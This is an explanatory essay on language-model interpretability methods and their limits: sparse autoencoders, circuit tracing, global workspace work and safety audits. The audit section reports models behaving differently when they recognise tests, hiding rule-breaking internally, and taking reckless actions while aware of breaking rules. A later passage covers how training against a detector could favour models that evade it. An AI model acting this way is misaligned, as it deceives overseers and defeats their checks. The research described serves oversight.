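Researchers also measure what the autoencoder misses by replacing the model's activations with the reconstruction and checking how much worse the model predicts text. Suppose the model's error is 2.0 normally, 10.0 without these activations and 2.4 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 7.6 of the 8 points, or 95%, but the remaining increase from 2.0 to 2.4 can be the difference between a good model and a much weaker one. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4, the model performed like one trained with about a tenth of the computing power.

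Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the team complains that the autoencoders' remaining error "shows no signs of going away". It also questions what a lower error would mean, since a drop from 5% to 4% wouldn't show whether the missing part includes something important, such as a rarely used ability to deceive.

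### Labels, and the trouble with checking them

Nobody can read 34 million features, so researchers have language models label them. In 2023 OpenAI had GPT-4 try this on all 307,200 units of this kind in GPT-2 XL:

1. GPT-4 saw passages that activated a unit and wrote a short explanation, such as "words about the weather".
2. It then used only the explanation to guess how active the unit would be on each word of other passages.
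3. The researchers scored the explanation by how well the guesses matched the real activations.

Most of the explanations scored poorly, and just over 1,000 scored 0.8 or more. Features from sparse autoencoders usually do better on tests like this, which seemed to suggest that these features were closer to a network's real parts.

In 2025 Thomas Heap and colleagues applied the same kind of test to language models with random weights, which had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on the models' activity, and in many settings the features' labels scored about as well as those from trained models. A random network still passes on information about which word it received, so a feature might respond only to "cat", and a labelling program could describe it perfectly. The score shows that the passages activating a feature have something in common, but not that the network learned the feature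 or uses it.

Anton Korznikov and colleagues (2026) tested autoencoders in two further ways. On artificial data with known features, the autoencoders explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 9% of the true features. Olshausen and Field's method had recovered the correct elements from artificial images, so success on one artificial dataset doesn't guarantee success on another. On real language models, autoencoders whose feature directions or activation patterns stayed partly random scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal ones.

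The features also depend on choices unrelated to the model. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained autoencoders with 131,000 features on the same layer of Llama 3 8B, changing only the random starting point. Only 30% of the features appeared in both. Physiologists, by contrast, can agree that a neuron exists even when they disagree about what it does.

Changing the size of the dictionary causes similar trouble. A larger one may split a feature for punctuation into separate features for commas and full stops. It may also leave gaps in a general feature, an effect called absorption. For example, a feature for words beginning with S might not activate on "short", because a separate feature for "short" already includes that information. Someone who trusted the label would wrongly conclude that the model hadn't represented the first letter. Patrick Leask and colleagues trained a second autoencoder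 on the directions found by the first and split one for Einstein into parts such as "scientist" and "Germany". They concluded that there is no single correct set of units to find this way.

### A simple probe does better

Even an arbitrary set of features could be useful. Google DeepMind tested this in 2025 by using features to detect harmful requests, including ones phrased to get around a model's safeguards. The team compared this approach with a linear probe, a weighted sum of activations fit to labelled examples. They expected a detector made from a few readable features to handle unfamiliar requests better, because it would have less chance to pick up accidental patterns.

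The probe was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar requests. A detector that used one feature couldn't fit the training examples well. One that used about 20 fit them, but did noticeably worse than the probe on unfamiliar requests. Probes also did worse when trained on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, so the autoencoder had lost some of the information they needed. Subhash Kantamneni and colleagues got a similar result on 113 datasets, where features gave no consistent advantage over ordinary methods, even when data were scarce or the labels contained errors.

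Autoencoders can still find things nobody thought to look for, whereas a probe needs examples of something the researcher already suspects. For instance, autoencoder features helped researchers discover that a model represents whether it knows facts about a person. Nanda's team accepts this argument from autoencoders' defenders, and recommends using autoencoders for exploration and a purpose-made dataset once researchers know what they want to study.

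Better training also reduces some of the defects. Matryoshka autoencoders contain nested dictionaries, and the smallest has to reconstruct the activity by itself. This keeps its general features general, which reduces absorption. Transcoders predict a layer's output from its input instead of copying its activity, so they describe a step of the computation. But the results of both methods still need to be compared with a random network and a simple probe.

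### Following one answer through a model

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Anthropic, 2025) used transcoders to trace how features affect each other in Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model had to complete "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The researchers replaced part of the model's computation with 30 million features, calculated how much each active feature contributed to later ones, and removed the weak links.

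The remaining diagram shows two steps. Features for Dallas activate features for Texas, which then combine with features for naming a capital to produce "Austin". The diagram also shows a weaker direct route from Dallas to Austin. To check the diagram, the researchers replaced the Texas features in the original model with California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a link between Dallas and Austin wouldn't have done this.

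Circuit tracing gave the researchers satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Even for these, the diagrams cover only part of the computation. They show which information moves between words, but not why the model's attention heads move it. Reading a diagram for a prompt of a few dozen words could take a person several hours. So circuit tracing can explain particular answers well, but a large collection of such explanations wouldn't automatically let researchers predict what the model will do with the next prompt.

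### Turning activations into sentences

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of the model learns to turn an activation into a description, and another learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Reinforcement learning rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, so a description that leaves out something important tends to get a lower reward.

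The training doesn't directly reward descriptions for being true or readable, but they became more informative as it went on. AI agents with the tool also did better than agents without it at investigating a model that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, and they could succeed even without seeing the model's training data. That matters because in an earlier exercise, the three of four teams that uncovered a model's hidden goal could also search its training data, and nobody could tell how much the interpretability tools had contributed.

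*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of an activation produced a given sentence of the description, and that the describing model may invent the thoughts it reports. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their case studies with other methods. Because such checks are necessary, the tool is better at suggesting hypotheses than at settling them.

### A theory borrowed from neuroscience

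Another new method began with global workspace theory, which holds that the brain has many specialised processes that run unconsciously, and that information becomes conscious when it enters a shared workspace that other processes can read. Gurnee and colleagues looked for something with a similar function in Anthropic's models in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). The neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, who helped develop the theory, discussed the work with the team over several rounds. They explain in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026) that the report changed partly in response to their queries.

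Because reportable information is the usual sign of conscious access, the researchers began by finding activity that makes a model more likely to say a particular word, either now or later. For each layer they calculated:

J = average of ∂(final activity) / ∂(activity at this layer)

The method averages effects over many positions in 1,000 prompts. Suppose a small increase in one direction raises the final score for "halfway" by 0.5 per unit in one context, 0.1 in another and 0.6 in a third. The average is 0.4, so an activity of 5 in that direction counts as 2 points towards "halfway". Averaging picks out words that the activity generally makes the model more likely to output, even if it is not about to output them in the current context. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the method found "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

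The team then tested whether this activity had the workspace's other properties. When they suppressed the activity, the model still wrote fluently but had trouble with complex reasoning that it didn't write down. If a model reasons with the same representations that it uses for speech, then teaching it what to say about a situation should also change how it acts there. To test this less obvious prediction, they trained a model to state ethical principles whenever someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and removing the new representations undid most of the improvement.

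This result is much stronger than a list of well-labelled features, because the theory predicted the outcome of an intervention that few people would otherwise have tried. But it comes from one company's work on its own models. Gurnee and colleagues also say their method handles only concepts that fit in a single word or word fragment, and finds little of interest in the first third of the layers. Workspaces in brains depend on loops of activity that language models lack. The team takes no position on whether the models have experiences.

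### Interpretability in safety audits

Companies have begun to use these tools before releasing models. When Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour unexpectedly fell to zero. The model had become better at recognising tests. Researchers found a direction for this recognition by taking the difference between the model's activations on two contrasting prompts. When they subtracted that direction during the tests, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. Nanda's team points out that sparse autoencoders did no better than this simple method, despite all the work put into them.

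Autoencoders were still part of the audit of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *White-Box Interpretability*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for the model, lists features with labels such as "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". According to a companion summary, *Section 4a*, researchers regularly found signs of concealment and rule-breaking inside the model while it misbehaved, even when its written reasoning contained none. In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless actions for a user, and that internal evidence indicated it was aware of breaking the rules as it did so. From the model's output alone, these actions could have looked like honest mistakes.

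The latest audit shows how hard such findings can be to interpret. An AI investigator with interpretability tools reviewed transcripts of Claude Mythos 5.2, and another model scored them. In 43% of the transcripts, the scorer judged that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figures for three earlier models were 36%, 35% and 32%. But cheema (2026) complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic didn't estimate how much the model's behaviour changed, or in which direction. Repeating the tests while suppressing the model's recognition that it is being tested, as researchers did for Sonnet 4.5, would give at least a rough answer.

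### Networks that people can explain completely

Other researchers start with networks small enough to explain in full. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer had learned modular addition, which is addition on a clock face. With 12 hours, 9 + 5 = 2. The network turns numbers into angles and combines them with a standard identity:

cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b

On a 12-hour clock each hour is 30 degrees, so 9 and 5 become 270 and 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, the same position as 60, which is 2 o'clock. The network scores each possible answer as the cosine of its angle from that position, so the right answer scores 1.

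The real network used 113 numbers instead of 12, which makes neighbouring answers hard to tell apart. With one hand going round the clock once, the right answer would score 1 and its neighbours 0.998. The network instead used five hands that turn at different speeds, or frequencies, and only the right answer scores highly on all of them. Removing any one of these five frequencies damaged the network's performance, while removing frequencies outside the five did no harm.

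This explanation covers all three of Marr's levels, and it works for inputs the researchers never tried. But when another group trained similar networks on the same task in 2023, some learned a different procedure. As with the lobster's stomach, explaining one system completely didn't explain every system that produces the same result.

Researchers can also train a network to be readable. In 2025 Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI forced almost all of a small language model's weights to be zero, so that each unit had few connections. One of the model's circuits closes quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. One unit detects that a quotation mark is present, another distinguishes single from double, and an attention head copies the answer to the end of the text. According to Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), the circuit for choosing between the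 names Mary and John in GPT-2 Small contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, while some sparse models handle tasks of roughly similar difficulty with about half a dozen channels and units.

The comparison makes the new method look slightly better than it is, because Gao's group built models to be easy to explain and the earlier researchers didn't. Randomly chosen units in the sparse models are also much harder to interpret than the units in the circuits the group selected. Gao accepts that this approach can't scale directly to the largest models, but thinks explaining one small language model completely would reveal patterns that help explain the next one.

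### Will there be a theory of deep learning?

In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) look for a theory of how networks learn. They note that nothing about training is hidden, but it is difficult to explain because the architecture, data, task and learning rule interact in complicated ways.

The case for optimism has five parts: simplified networks that people can solve exactly, limits such as infinite width that make the mathematics easier, simple laws for overall performance, progress in separating the effects of training settings, and patterns that recur across very different networks. One solvable case has two weights in a row, whose product u should reach a target s. If the weights start out equal, then under gradual training:

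du/dt = 2u(s − u)

Starting from 0.01, u gets halfway to a target of 4 after 0.75 units of time and halfway to a target of 1 after 2.3. A larger network of this type can learn several patterns, and the equation predicts that it will learn the strongest first, with long pauses followed by rapid progress. Larger and more realistic networks often behave similarly.

Simon and colleagues call the emerging theory of deep learning "learning mechanics" and expect it to relate to interpretability as physics relates to biology. Their evidence makes it plausible that a compact theory of learning exists, though they admit that engineers still make little use of theory when training networks day to day. Interpretability researchers might also use such a theory to predict which structures to expect. But it mostly aims to predict averages and totals, as a theory of gases does, so researchers couldn't use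 it to determine whether one particular model has learned to hide a goal.

### Ambitious and pragmatic interpretability

By late 2025, leading researchers openly disagreed about whether to keep aiming for a complete account of large models. Nanda had once hoped for one, but said in an interview that he didn't "see a realistic world" in which people would understand enough to give robust guarantees (*Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*). His team now starts with a safety problem and tries the simplest method first. It judges progress by a "proxy task", a measurable stand-in for the real goal, such as discovering what a model was secretly trained to do. The team thinks researchers easily fool themselves without such tasks, and says its own early work on autoencoders went too slowly because it measured reconstruction error instead.

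Gao still wants to understand networks fully. He compares the pragmatic approach to fixing a program by printing a few values at a time, and full understanding to using a debugger that exposes several wrong assumptions at once. A fix that works for unknown reasons may also stop working on future models, and nobody will know when. Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, shares Gao's ambition. Its *On Optimism for Interpretability* says people can build frontier systems they understand.

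The dispute is partly about how science makes progress. In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Richard Ngo argued that Newton and Darwin couldn't have predicted the uses of their theories, so choosing research by its expected benefits may rule out the biggest discoveries. Another commenter replied that most progress is incremental. Ideas that neuroscience borrowed from other fields partly support Ngo, but they also support Nanda's team, because those ideas became convincing only by passing tests.

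Both sides say they have such tests, but they would accept very different results as success.

| Aim | What would count as success | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Full understanding | A model works as well as before when its activations are replaced by ones calculated from people's explanations | Possible only for small networks or selected circuits |
| Pragmatic interpretability | Looking inside the model solves a safety problem better than simpler methods do | Several successes in audits, often with simple tools |
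| Learning mechanics | A few principles predict how realistic networks will train | Accurate for simplified networks and some overall trends |

Gao said in 2025 that every existing method scored exactly zero on the strictest tests he could think of. He took this as a reason to make the tests gradually harder instead of giving up on them. That is reasonable, but a rising score on an easier test could repeat the problem with reconstruction error.

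### Does safety require a full account?

Dario Amodei's *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) set Anthropic the goal of reliably detecting most problems in a model by 2027. This goal is more modest than fully explaining a model, and the audits suggest that parts of it are achievable. Researchers didn't need to understand all of Sonnet 4.5 to find that it behaved differently in tests.

Ruling out a problem is much harder than finding one. A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* pointed out that even one fully reliable answer about a model requires showing that nothing else in the model would change that answer. A dictionary that leaves part of the model's activity unexplained can't show this. The commenter doubted that people could ever take in enough detail to do it, and thought anyone who settled for less was doing pragmatic work.

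A detector could still be reliable enough if researchers knew how often it failed. Suppose one finds the hidden goal in 90 of 100 models deliberately trained to have one. That 10% failure rate might not apply to goals that arose by accident, because they might look different inside the model, and there are hardly any confirmed examples to test the detector on. The rate could also change if developers use the detector during training, because training could then favour models that misbehave in ways the detector misses. Gao's supporters argue that a deeper understanding would be harder to evade and would help developers remove the cause of a problem. This seems to be the best safety argument for the ambitious programme.

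A company can therefore delay a release because an audit found a hidden goal, even if nobody understands the rest of the model. But if the audit finds nothing, the company can't conclude that the model has no hidden goal unless it knows how often the audit would miss one.
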